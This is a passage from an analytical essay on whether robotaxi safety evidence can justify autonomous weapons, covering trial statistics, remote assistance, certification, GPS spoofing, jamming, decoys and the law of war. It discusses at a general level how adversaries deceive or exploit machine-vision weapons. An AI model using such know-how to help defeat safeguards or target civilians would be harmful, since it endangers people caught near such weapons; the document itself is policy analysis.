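Waymo answers that its remote agents supply information in unusual or difficult situations while the car remains responsible for driving. It says this help has been part of the design from the start, and that an outside audit found the system autonomous by industry standards. J3016 likewise distinguishes remote assistance, meaning advice, from remote driving. Federal crash data don't separate the two, so it is hard for outsiders to check what each company's staff do.

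Both sides accept that remote staff help the cars. The crash rates are therefore a fair measure of the service that cars and staff provide together, but they don't show how the cars would perform without the staff. Waymo's published rates don't separate trips with remote help from trips without it.

A weapon designer who cites Waymo's record as evidence for full autonomy would have to provide an equivalent of Waymo's remote staff. The car in Austin could stay stopped until somebody replied. A munition in its final dive can't wait, and jamming may prevent a request for help from reaching anyone. The remote agent in Austin also gave a wrong answer without any enemy interference, and the car had been behaving correctly until then.

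### How many trials a weapon would need

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 trials. The statistical rule applied earlier to the munition's inspections, called the "rule of three", follows from a short calculation.

If the weapon fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers need enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

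*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials, and every failure raises that number.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

A weapon that exactly meets the standard doesn't have a good chance of passing. Even one that fails on average only once in 100,000 trials has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

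A driverless fleet has to cover a very long distance to show that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

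Whether a weapon could earn such a record depends on whether a trial is a single inspection or a complete attack. The hypothetical munition inspects about 50 civilian vehicles in a half-hour mission, so 600 flights with a disabled warhead would provide 30,000 inspections. An air force could afford a programme that large, but no force is likely to fire 30,000 live munitions to test one model. Thirty live firings without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

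The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Flying past the same ten lorries 3,000 times doesn't give 30,000 independent trials. A taxi company has an advantage because its cars collect evidence during ordinary work on the streets where they will keep operating. A munition may spend years in storage before its first use in a war, in a country where nobody tested it, against an enemy who tries to make it fail.

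### Simulation, test ranges and software updates

Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer trials than showing that it is good. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that, like Waymo's taxis, is Level 4. In simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan, it showed only 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

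Tests like these could cheaply identify a poor weapon before anyone used it. Simulation is especially useful because a computer can run 30,000 engagements overnight. But every run would rely on the same model of the world, so any mistake in the model, such as omitting crane lorries because the programmers didn't think of them, would affect all the runs.

Cummings therefore argues that simulation alone can't prepare an AI system for use, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges. Companies and several countries could share the cost and the data. A range also contains only what its designers put there, apart from natural conditions such as dust and low sun, which nobody has to model. Still, Liu and colleagues found unsafe situations that nobody had known about, so systematic testing can reveal some surprises early.

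A software update makes it unclear how much of the old evidence still counts. In the strictest view, the updated weapon is a new weapon and the count goes back to zero. Waymo evaluates each new software release separately before use, and it combines the miles from all releases because dividing them would leave too few for firm conclusions. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of the service, but it provides less assurance about the latest release.

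The Boeing 737 MAX, which Cummings's 2021 article cites, shows how much a small change can matter. Its airframe belonged to a family that had flown for more than fifty years, and people treated the aircraft as mature, but its new control software was not. Cummings adds that the scale NASA and the Pentagon use to rate technology's maturity never mentions software.

Weapon testers could reduce the cost of updates by recording the sensor data from their 600 flights and running each new version of the software on it. This would show whether an update had made the software worse at recognising those vehicles. If engineers had used the same recordings to correct earlier mistakes, the software might have learned to recognise those particular lorries, and the test would not be a fresh one. The testers would therefore need to keep some recordings away from the engineers and collect new ones regularly.

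### Secrecy and the missing reports

Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company had to report its crashes and chose to publish its miles. No comparable duty to report publicly applies to autonomous weapons. To calculate a weapon's error rate, an outsider would need to know how many wrongful engagements it had made and either how many hours it had searched or how many objects it had inspected. A fair comparison with soldiers would also require their error rate in the same job.

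An armed force may not know the first of these numbers itself. A car crash in a city usually leaves witnesses, a damaged vehicle and an insurance claim, but after a strike behind enemy lines the attackers may have only the munition's last images, which come from the sensor that made the mistake.

Requiring companies to report crashes doesn't ensure that the reports are complete or accurate. Teoh and colleagues found duplicate records, vague accounts of damage and descriptions that companies had partly or wholly blacked out. The operators write these descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with separate data on where the vehicles had touched. Of 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, the model identified only seven. Jang attributes the gap to how operators frame their accounts.

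Cummings criticises the car companies for not sharing what they learn. Airlines shared accident reports in the 1990s, and she credits this with solving problems that came with new automation. Armed forces that need to hide a weapon's failures from an enemy could still report every wrongful engagement, along with the weapon's total use, to an independent body with security clearance. Allies that fly the same munition could combine their records, which would also give them more trials.

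### Certification before use

Cummings thinks weapons move too fast for people to oversee, so she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of the more familiar "meaningful human control". Someone would decide beforehand whether the evidence justifies using the weapon at all. She opposes a general ban on AI in weapons because the same technology runs household devices and plans routes for aircraft. She wants the United Nations, NATO and interested governments to agree on specific test protocols, and she warns that the United States has cut its staff for testing AI.

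She treats weapons that use generative AI as the most dangerous case, partly because such systems can produce different outputs from the same input. Some of the poor test scores she cites come from GPT-4 and other models that are now several generations old, but her concern about variable outputs doesn't depend on those scores. Variable outputs make certification harder because testers have to show a recognition program each image many times, whereas once is enough if the program always gives the same answer to the same image.

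The Austin incident supports her doubts about supervision, since a remote supervisor gave a worse answer than the car's own decision to stop. Her crash data, however, suggest a problem with certification. If the most common kinds of crash became apparent only in real traffic, an examiner who certified the cars before then would have missed them. Better test ranges would help, but examiners can't be sure that a range will include the conditions that cause the next unexpected failure.

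Carmakers deal with this by first putting a few cars on easy streets, then using those cars' record to justify adding more cars and harder streets. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and cites researchers who consider it unavoidable because early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

A weapon could follow a similar path. An examiner might first certify it only for flights with a disabled warhead, then for attacks that an operator approves, and then for attacks on equipment in empty areas that someone is watching. Each certificate would state the software version, the permitted conditions, the number of trials and the failure rate those trials support. Operators could continue to supervise the weapon wherever they have time to do so.

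War makes gradual expansion difficult, because a commander under attack won't want to wait for another 600 flights. It also makes a certificate difficult to withdraw. California suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks after the crash in San Francisco, and the city's residents could still take a bus or an ordinary taxi. An examiner who grounded a munition during a battle might leave soldiers with nothing else to use.

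## Adversaries and deliberate deception

A car's ODD depends on the assumption that nothing in the surroundings is trying to make the car fail, which engineers seldom have to state. Fog forms regardless of how weak a car's camera is. Other road users may be careless or drunk, but nearly all of them want to avoid a crash, and many of them help. Schraagen gives the example of the "Pittsburgh left", in which an oncoming driver lets someone turn across the traffic as soon as the light goes green.

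A weapon operates among people whose lives may depend on making it fail. Scharre points out that everyone who runs a nuclear power plant or a spacecraft wants it to work safely, whereas armed forces have their systems because they have adversaries. Neither side can rely on the other to clear up a misunderstanding. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Soviets could have used a hotline to ask the Americans, but a denial would not have shown that the alarm was false, since a real attacker would have denied it too. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

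### When an enemy chooses the conditions

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a weapon fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary encounters and in 20 per cent of encounters of one rare kind, such as those with a low sun directly behind the target. If *q* is the share of encounters that are of the rare kind, then:

*overall failure rate = (1 − q) × 0.1% + q × 20%*

| Share of rare encounters (*q*) | Overall failure rate |
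|---|---|
| 0.1%, by chance | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50%, because the enemy can produce them half the time | 10% |

The weapon is the same in every row, but it fails more than 80 times as often in the last row as in the first. An enemy launcher crew can choose to drive when the sun is low.

The enemy's choices also change which fault engineers should fix first. If engineers cut ordinary failures tenfold, the rate in natural conditions falls from 0.12 to 0.03 per cent, but the rate in the last row stays at 10 per cent. If they instead halve the failures in rare encounters, the natural rate barely changes, but the rate in the last row falls to 5 per cent. A manager seeking the best average on a test range would choose the first repair, which does almost nothing against this enemy.

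Ordinary testing might not reveal the weakness. Among 3,000 natural encounters, only about three would be of the rare kind, and there would be a 55 per cent chance that none of them would cause a failure.

An enemy would more than double the failure rate by producing the rare case only 1 per cent of the time. Assuming that it could do so half the time is demanding, because it would have to discover the weakness and keep exploiting it while the weapon's owners look for a remedy.

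Enemies can defeat a weapon's limits in four ways. The table applies each to the hypothetical munition that searches 10 square kilometres for missile launchers for 30 minutes.

| Problem | Example | Can the munition detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy pushes it outside its limits | Jamming cuts off satellite navigation | Usually |
| The enemy makes it register that it is still inside them | A false signal shifts its measured position by 20 km | Only if another instrument disagrees |
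| The enemy shows it false targets or hides real ones | A dummy launcher stands in a field | Only if its sensors can tell the dummy from the real thing |
| The enemy learns the limits and exploits them | A launcher crew stays under cover until the 30 minutes are over | No, because everything is working as designed |

### Jamming and the pressure for more autonomy

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. A Ukrainian officer says in Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* that electronic warfare suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones detected in his team's sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims to have neutralised about 7,500 of the 11,500 Russian drones it detected in a year, or 65 per cent. Both sources have an interest in reporting high figures. Even so, such drones seem to lose their signal routinely, whereas a carmaker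 can usually treat an exit from the ODD as an exception.

Jamming encourages designers to build weapons that nobody can supervise. The invented munition is allowed to attack only when it has working satellite navigation and a radio link. Near a front line like Ukraine's, where jamming can block both, its owners would soon want a version that needs neither. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, relaying a report in The Telegraph, describes drones that navigate by camera and terrain recognition and attack targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators without sending any signal.

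The managing director of the German drone maker Quantum Systems doubts that AI can yet navigate reliably over long distances, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles*.

Jamming does at least cause an obvious fault. The munition's software can detect that it has no position and begin its fallback.

### False positions and false times

Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine, so the fallback may never begin. If the signal places the munition in the middle of its authorised square when it is really 20 kilometres away, the munition will pass the geofence check. Its log would also show the false position, so an investigator who read it later would see no sign that the munition had left its area.

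Ukrainian long-range drones have repeatedly ended up in countries their operators were not attacking. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania blames Russian spoofing. In May one drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia, and a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in the region, up from three at the start of 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister says Russia diverted the drones deliberately.

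Ukraine defends its own cities in a similar way. Its Lima system makes navigation equipment around Kyiv show a position in Peru. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*, the manufacturer claims that Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones and over 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. The New York Times could not confirm these figures.

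Mint notes that interference can unintentionally send a diverted weapon into a civilian area. The attacker didn't choose that place, and the defender may not have chosen it either. When a car leaves its route, the maker can investigate and correct the fault, but a weapon's designers are working against the people who divert it, and neither side can see what the other has done.

False satellite signals can give the wrong time as well as the wrong position. Mediafax quotes Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, as saying that Russia broadcasts times that are wrong by years or even decades, which can crash a drone's software. A munition that took the time from satellites instead of its own clock might therefore measure its 30 minutes incorrectly.

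### Decoys and disguises

Russia uses inflatable decoy tanks, aircraft and air-defence systems from Chinese makers, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). Some replica aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The makers advertise models that also imitate the heat and radio signals of the real equipment, but their advertisements are poor evidence that a replica will deceive a particular sensor.

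Other decoys are airborne. Russia sent more than 800 exploding drones and decoys into Ukraine in a single night in September 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Russia made drone production a supreme priority. Now it swarms the skies* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) describes wooden decoys whose false radar signatures make air defences mistake them for something as large as a transport plane. Ukrainian gunners may fire 30 to 40 shells at one drone without hitting it, which costs up to $360,000 at about $9,000 a shell.

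Adversaries can use decoys to exploit a safety limit. If a person must reset an automatic gun after every three engagements, three wooden decoys would be enough to stop it from firing until the reset.

Russian troops have also tried to hide real targets by painting lorries with zebra stripes. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys as saying that striped lorries are unlikely to appear in training data, so recognition software may miss them. Humphreys told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that a human can easily see through the disguise. Engineers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

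The paint may not work. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and software and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera.

People fall for decoys too. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that a Ukrainian steel company had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, and that Ukraine's air force chief later said Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot systems and aircraft. People probably chose at least some of those targets. Deception is therefore not a general argument for or against autonomy. The striped lorries do suggest that people can adapt to a new disguise faster than trained software, although training on more varied images might narrow the gap.

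The danger decoys pose to civilians depends partly on where they stand. An attack on a decoy in an empty field wastes a warhead but harms nobody. Russian troops have placed uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to distract drones with machine vision, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. Nobody has reliable data on whether this works, but a munition that attacked a mannequin might kill somebody driving past.

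Disguising launchers can also endanger civilians, even if the enemy never presents a false target. To catch striped launchers, the munition's designers might widen its target profile to accept less exact matches. Suppose this raised the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target from one in a thousand to five in a thousand. In a mission that inspects 50 civilian vehicles, the expected number of such mistakes would rise from 0.05 to 0.25.

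### Limits that the enemy has learned

An enemy may work around a weapon's limits without interfering with its sensors. Russia's air defences were designed to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, but Ukraine attacks with drones that fly slowly and very low. Thomas Withington of RUSI says in La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* that, after years of fighting, the Russian systems "by and large have given up their secrets". His rule of thumb is that one drone in ten gets through.

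Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking" and gives a possible example from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. American prosecutors later accused a London trader of using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a regulator held him partly responsible for conditions that led to the crash. Researchers dispute how much he contributed.

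An enemy can exploit the munition's limits in a similar way. If it never attacks within 500 metres of a mapped hospital, a launcher crew can park 400 metres from one. If it won't attack when anyone on foot is within 150 metres of the target, the crew can keep someone standing beside the launcher. These rules protect patients and passers-by, but they also give the enemy a reason to move closer to them.

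Scharre wants operators to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can also predict it can plan around it. To be less predictable to the enemy, the commander can vary things that the munition doesn't control, such as when it is launched and which area it searches. This is better than making the weapon itself behave randomly, which would leave the commander unable to judge whether an attack was safe.

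A learned weakness also affects every copy of the weapon, so an enemy who has found one reliable trick may cause a hundred munitions to make the same mistake at once. Scharre warns that an adversary might find a way to turn many autonomous weapons on their own side. A human operator is harder to use in this way because a person can refuse an order that makes no sense.

### Whether war destroys the conditions that AI needs

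Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, in the sense of filling in missing information, such as what an image shows. An organisation still needs good data and settled judgement about what to do with the result. Companies get both from stable institutions, including shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and customers whose behaviour changes little from year to year. War undermines these institutions, so Lindsay expects AI's commercial success to be a poor guide to its performance in combat.

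Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that two other researchers consider favourable for machine learning. War usually lacks a large set of comparable examples, because every war is unusual, and it lacks clear feedback, because its goals are vague and disputed. Successful learning also requires a pattern that doesn't change quickly. One condition, tolerance for error, seems easier to meet in war, though Lindsay notes that it disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

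In a passage that Schraagen quotes, Lindsay goes further and says that war "destroys" the conditions that make AI viable. The striped lorries support a weaker claim, that war shortens the useful life of data because the enemy can make last month's data misleading. War still produces a great deal of data, and engineers use it. VietNamNet's *‘Lá chắn vô hình’ Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian firms update the software of their jamming equipment almost weekly from signals recorded at the front. Outdated data is therefore a serious problem for a munition that spends five years in storage and a smaller one for a drone with recently updated software.

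The claim is also weaker for simple tasks. A ship's gun that fires at anything fast and incoming relies on how missiles move, which an enemy can't change as easily as the paint on a lorry. Lindsay accepts that armed forces can automate standardised tasks and expects them to use AI mostly in more orderly settings.

Schraagen uses Lindsay's argument to calm fears about "killer robots", suggesting that the frightening scenarios may never happen if drones tested in peacetime aren't robust enough for war. He draws a comparison with driverless cars, which companies had promised for years and failed to deliver. That comparison is much weaker now that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. His conclusion also doesn't follow, because an army that is losing may use an unreliable weapon, and the unreliability makes it more dangerous to civilians.

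### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits a good deal of deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, provided they break no other rule of the law of war. Inflatable tanks, zebra stripes and mannequins in uniform are ordinary ruses.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or requires the enemy to grant protection, with intent to betray that trust. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The rule exists because soldiers who expect such tricks will stop sparing people who really are surrendering, wounded or civilian.

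Euromaidan Press reports that Russia typically launches its Shahed attack drones from vehicles disguised as civilian lorries. A soldier who drives such a lorry up to a checkpoint and opens fire commits perfidy if anyone is killed, wounded or captured as a result. It is less clear whether a crew commits perfidy if it uses the disguise only to avoid detection before launching drones at a distant city. Either way, the disguise endangers real lorry drivers.

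If a soldier poses as a civilian in front of a munition that has no operator, it is unclear whether he commits perfidy, because there may be nobody present whose trust he could betray. One reasonable answer is that he betrays the people who programmed the munition to spare civilians. Otherwise, an army that built such protections would lose the benefit of the rule against perfidy.

A weapon's limits also have to hold when the enemy breaks the law. A weapon that ignores everything that looks like a civilian lorry will let a disguised launcher escape, but one that attacks suspicious lorries will sometimes kill a civilian driver. Letting the launcher escape is the safer default, although it rewards the side that used the disguise.

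### Publishing the limits or hiding them

Investigators can hold someone accountable for an attack only if they know the weapon's limits. SIPRI cites a principle, which governments endorsed in 2019, that accountability can't pass to machines and must run through a responsible chain of human command. But a full list of the weapon's limits would also help the enemy evade it. If people knew which vehicles it attacks, a farmer could keep away from them, but a launcher crew could choose a better disguise.

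A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to Russian camouflage but would not give specifics. According to Mint, Ukraine also won't say how often electronic warfare, rather than an in-flight failure, brings down a missile. If a missile hits houses, the residents may therefore be unable to find out whether it malfunctioned or was deliberately diverted.

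Governments could reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy by deciding separately when to disclose each kind of limit. They could publish that every mission has a time limit, an area and a list of target types, along with the longest time and largest area any commander may authorise, since an enemy gains little from knowing these maximums. The exact figures for one mission are sensitive while the munition is flying, but usually much less so a month later. Sensor weaknesses need to stay secret longest, until engineers fix them.

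Investigators also need to know whether anyone rewrote the limits after an attack went wrong. Before launch, a commander could give an encrypted record of the limits to an independent body and publish a short code calculated from that record. The code reveals nothing useful about a properly encrypted record, but if anyone later changed a figure, the record would no longer produce the published code.

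Secrecy also becomes less useful as the fighting goes on. If Ukraine has learned the secrets of Russia's air defences, continued silence about them mainly keeps the public uninformed. A rule could account for this by requiring officials to release old limits after a fixed period unless they can show that the enemy still doesn't know them.

### Interference on the road

In fairness to the car comparison, road vehicles face interference too. Lima affects car navigation as well as missiles, and TechRadar mentions a transport app in Ukraine that estimated a journey at 12,276 minutes, or more than eight days. Finland's rescue services can no longer rely on GPS alone, according to Mediafax. Carmakers therefore have a reason to specify what a vehicle should do when it calculates its position incorrectly, and weapon designers could borrow their methods.

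The reply shows that an ODD can include hostile conditions, but not that cars and weapons face threats of similar scale. Someone who steps in front of a driverless taxi for fun gains little and risks arrest, and the taxi can stop. An army can assign hundreds of engineers to defeating one weapon, and it saves its own soldiers' lives if they succeed.

Civilian systems also have regulators who can intervene. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price falls too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre notes that nobody can call a similar halt in war, so armed forces have to build their own safeguards.

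### Limits that need no perception

Those safeguards can include limits that don't depend on recognising anything. Fuel is one such limit, because no radio signal can add to it. A timer that runs independently is another, because a false satellite signal can't affect it. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in contact despite jamming but limits the drone's range to the cable's reach, almost 20 kilometres according to Mediafax. The cable also makes a drone slower and less manoeuvrable, according to Fakti.bg.

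These limits are much harder to deceive, but they are crude. At 60 metres per second, the invented munition can fly 108 kilometres in its 30 minutes. If a false signal defeats the geofence and only the timer still works, the munition could come down anywhere in a circle of more than 36,000 square kilometres around the point where the timer started, although its commander authorised 10 square kilometres. A planner who doesn't trust satellite navigation should ask who lives within that circle, or set a much shorter time.

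Inertial navigation comes between the two. It estimates position by measuring the weapon's own movements, so it needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. Kyiv Post's *Pokrova Electronic Warfare System* reports a drift of about 5 kilometres for every 100 flown by a Shahed drone, while VietNamNet reports about 2 kilometres per 100 for weapons that have lost their satellite signal.

Suppose the munition starts at the centre of its square, 1.6 kilometres from the nearest edge, and its error grows steadily. The error could carry it over the edge after about nine minutes at the higher rate of drift, or about 22 minutes at the lower rate. A better instrument would extend these times. Inertial navigation can also expose a false signal if the two give different positions. It would easily detect a jump from Kyiv to Peru, but not an error smaller than its own drift.

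These limits restrict how far a deceived munition can travel and how long it can operate, but they don't help it tell a launcher from a decoy. An enemy who learns the time limit can still wait it out.

### Testing with an opposing team

Testers can also bring in an opposing team whose job is to make the weapon fail. The Pentagon's directive already calls for confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt. In the example with the low sun, such a team might find the weakness in a week, while 3,000 ordinary trials could easily miss it. The team could then test the rare case a few hundred times and measure the 20 per cent failure rate directly.

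However, testing a weapon against an opposing team doesn't establish how likely an enemy is to behave in a given way. Suppose a weapon has ten weaknesses, each of which makes it fail in 20 per cent of the encounters where it arises. If all ten arise equally often by chance and the team finds and fixes nine, these failures drop by 90 per cent. But if an enemy can make the tenth arise in half of all encounters, the weapon still fails in about 10 per cent of them. Fixing the nine still helps, because the enemy has to spend longer looking for the one that remains.

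The team also has less time and less at stake than a real enemy, who may capture the weapon and take it apart. Lindsay thinks ranges and exercises can supply training data for some tactical situations, but that systems trained this way will still meet many surprises in combat. An enemy will also try to make real encounters differ from the trials, so testers should report any failure rate together with how long the team took to defeat the weapon and what equipment it used.

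## Lethal force and the judgements that the law requires

A carmaker limits an automated feature to certain conditions to prevent injuries, and every injury counts as a failure. A weapon is meant to destroy things, and often to kill people, so counting the harm it does can't show how well it works. Somebody first has to separate the harm the law allows from the harm it forbids, which often takes human judgement.

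### Two directions of error

A munition can attack the wrong target or fail to attack one it should. Either mistake can kill people. A missile launcher that the munition fails to attack, for example, may later fire on a town.

Recognition software typically scores how closely an object matches the target profile, and the weapon attacks if the score is above a threshold. The table gives invented results for 100 missions by the munition that searches for missile launchers. On each mission, the munition encounters one launcher and 50 civilian vehicles.

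| Threshold | Launchers missed, out of 100 | Civilian vehicles misread, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 15 | 5 |
| Loose | 5 | 25 |

The medium threshold catches 25 more launchers than the strict one and adds 4.5 misreadings, or one civilian vehicle for every five or six extra launchers. The loose threshold catches only 10 more launchers than the medium one and adds 20 misreadings, or two civilian vehicles for every extra launcher. A better sensor could improve both columns, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

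Car engineers face a similar choice between braking for shadows and missing pedestrians. Both errors injure road users in the same city, so the engineers can aim for the fewest total injuries. The munition's errors harm either drivers near the launcher or whoever the launcher would have hit, and an army will tend to care more about its own side.

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and co-author of the Mitchell Institute's proposal for levels of autonomy, argues that critics neglect the harm that follows from failing to stop an enemy. He questions whether it is moral to avoid possible collateral damage while allowing an adversary's certain crimes. He is right that restraint can have victims, but the crimes are not always certain, since a missed launcher may never fire or another weapon may stop it. The loose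 threshold, by contrast, makes some misreadings almost inevitable.

### The missing human baseline

Waymo's cars and human drivers use the same streets for the same purpose, so researchers can compare their crash rates. The munition has several possible baselines, and the result depends on which one is used. Suppose that over the same 100 missions a crew watching a video feed would misread two civilian vehicles, and an artillery barrage would hit 30. The munition at its medium threshold misreads five, which is worse than the crew, much better than the artillery and, for the people in those vehicles, worse than no attack.

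Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, the closest parallel to the human driver. But armed forces don't publish how often soldiers make mistakes in the same job, and the law doesn't set a standard either. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI report based partly on a workshop with 27 legal experts, finds no legal threshold for accuracy in recognising targets and no maximum failure rate.

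Even if the risk were quantified, somebody would have to decide whether to accept it. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues distinguish the size of a risk (its likelihood and severity) from a community's "appetite" for it. British safety-critical industries make a similar judgement when they class risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable.

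It is hard to say which community should set the tolerance for a weapon. San Francisco's residents could ride in the driverless taxis on their streets, and their state's officials could suspend a permit, even though the residents hadn't each agreed to share the streets. A farmer in the munition's search area gets no benefit from the weapon, has no vote in the country that launched it, and may be unable to leave because of poverty or coercion. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested groups to set the tolerance, but concede that it is difficult to define a global community for this purpose.

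The total number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If a new weapon makes half as many errors per mission but is cheap enough that commanders fly three times as many missions, the total rises by half.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war balances a state's interest in fighting effectively against its interest in limiting harm, as *Out of the loop* explains. Four rules in Additional Protocol I of 1977 matter most for autonomous weapons:

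- *Distinction*: attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- *Proportionality*: they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- *Precautions in attack*: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules.
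- *Protection of people out of the fight* (*hors de combat*): they must not attack people who are in their power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against legal critics, points out that these rules allow an attack even when the attacker knows that civilians will die, provided the target is military, the attacker has minimised the harm to civilians, and that harm is proportionate.

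A sensor can check part of each rule, and a preset limit can substitute for some of what the sensor cannot check. The entries below are inferences.

| Rule | What a sensor might check | What a limit might approximate | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether an object looks like a launcher | Attack only military equipment, away from similar civilian vehicles | Whether an ordinary lorry or building is in military use |
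| Proportionality | Roughly how many people are nearby | Attack only where nobody expects civilians for the next hour | How much the target matters |
| Precautions | Whether a vehicle has entered the danger area | A small warhead, a short flight and a recent look at the area | Whether another method would do less harm |
| Surrender and wounds | Raised hands, or a body lying still | Do not target people | Whether someone is giving up or can still fight |

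Distinction is easiest for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a public building becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which may change by the hour. A weapon can select targets badly, so Deptula is wrong to argue that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets.

The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. An engineer could program a munition not to attack when its recognition score is below 95 per cent, but a high score for "lorry" doesn't show whether the lorry carries ammunition. Most or all of the experts in Stockholm accepted such a threshold as an extra safeguard, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

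Proportionality is harder to program because the value of a target depends on the commander's plan. Bruun and colleagues report the objection that users would have to put numbers on the values they assign to each factor. A strict limit, such as "no civilians expected in this area for the next hour", avoids that calculation. If the commander has good reason to expect no civilian harm, the harm can't be excessive, however little the target is worth. But the limit also rules out some lawful attacks, such as one on a launcher that is about to fire at a city while a single farmer stands nearby.

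Precautions include rethinking how to attack. Deptula commanded the operation that enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the Iraqi military had placed air-defence weapons beside legally protected sites. He ordered the use of bombs without explosives, which could destroy the weapons by impact. A munition that could only attack or hold fire would not have had this option.

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody is watching, because a change can hardly "become apparent" to anyone. Some experts in Stockholm concluded that governments must design weapons so that users can still take this precaution. Others thought that a weapon nobody can stop might be lawful in limited circumstances. The stricter view is more convincing when civilians are nearby, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by putting fewer cameras on its weapons.

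### Recognising surrender and wounds

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, gives two reasons why machines may struggle to recognise surrender. First, a machine that can find a soldier must also detect that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands, perhaps through smoke. Second, the signals of surrender vary with the situation, and interpreting them requires some grasp of what people intend.

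*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that the law doesn't require attackers to guess whether someone intends to surrender. The person surrendering must express this intention clearly, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands or by showing a white flag. Ships can signal surrender by lowering their flags, and aircraft by waggling their wings. The article maintains that machines can reliably recognise such signals and that some weapons already have this capability.

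The reply weakens Sparrow's point about intentions, and computer vision has improved since 2015. But the duty not to attack also covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a sensor too poor to register raised hands doesn't by itself excuse the attacker.

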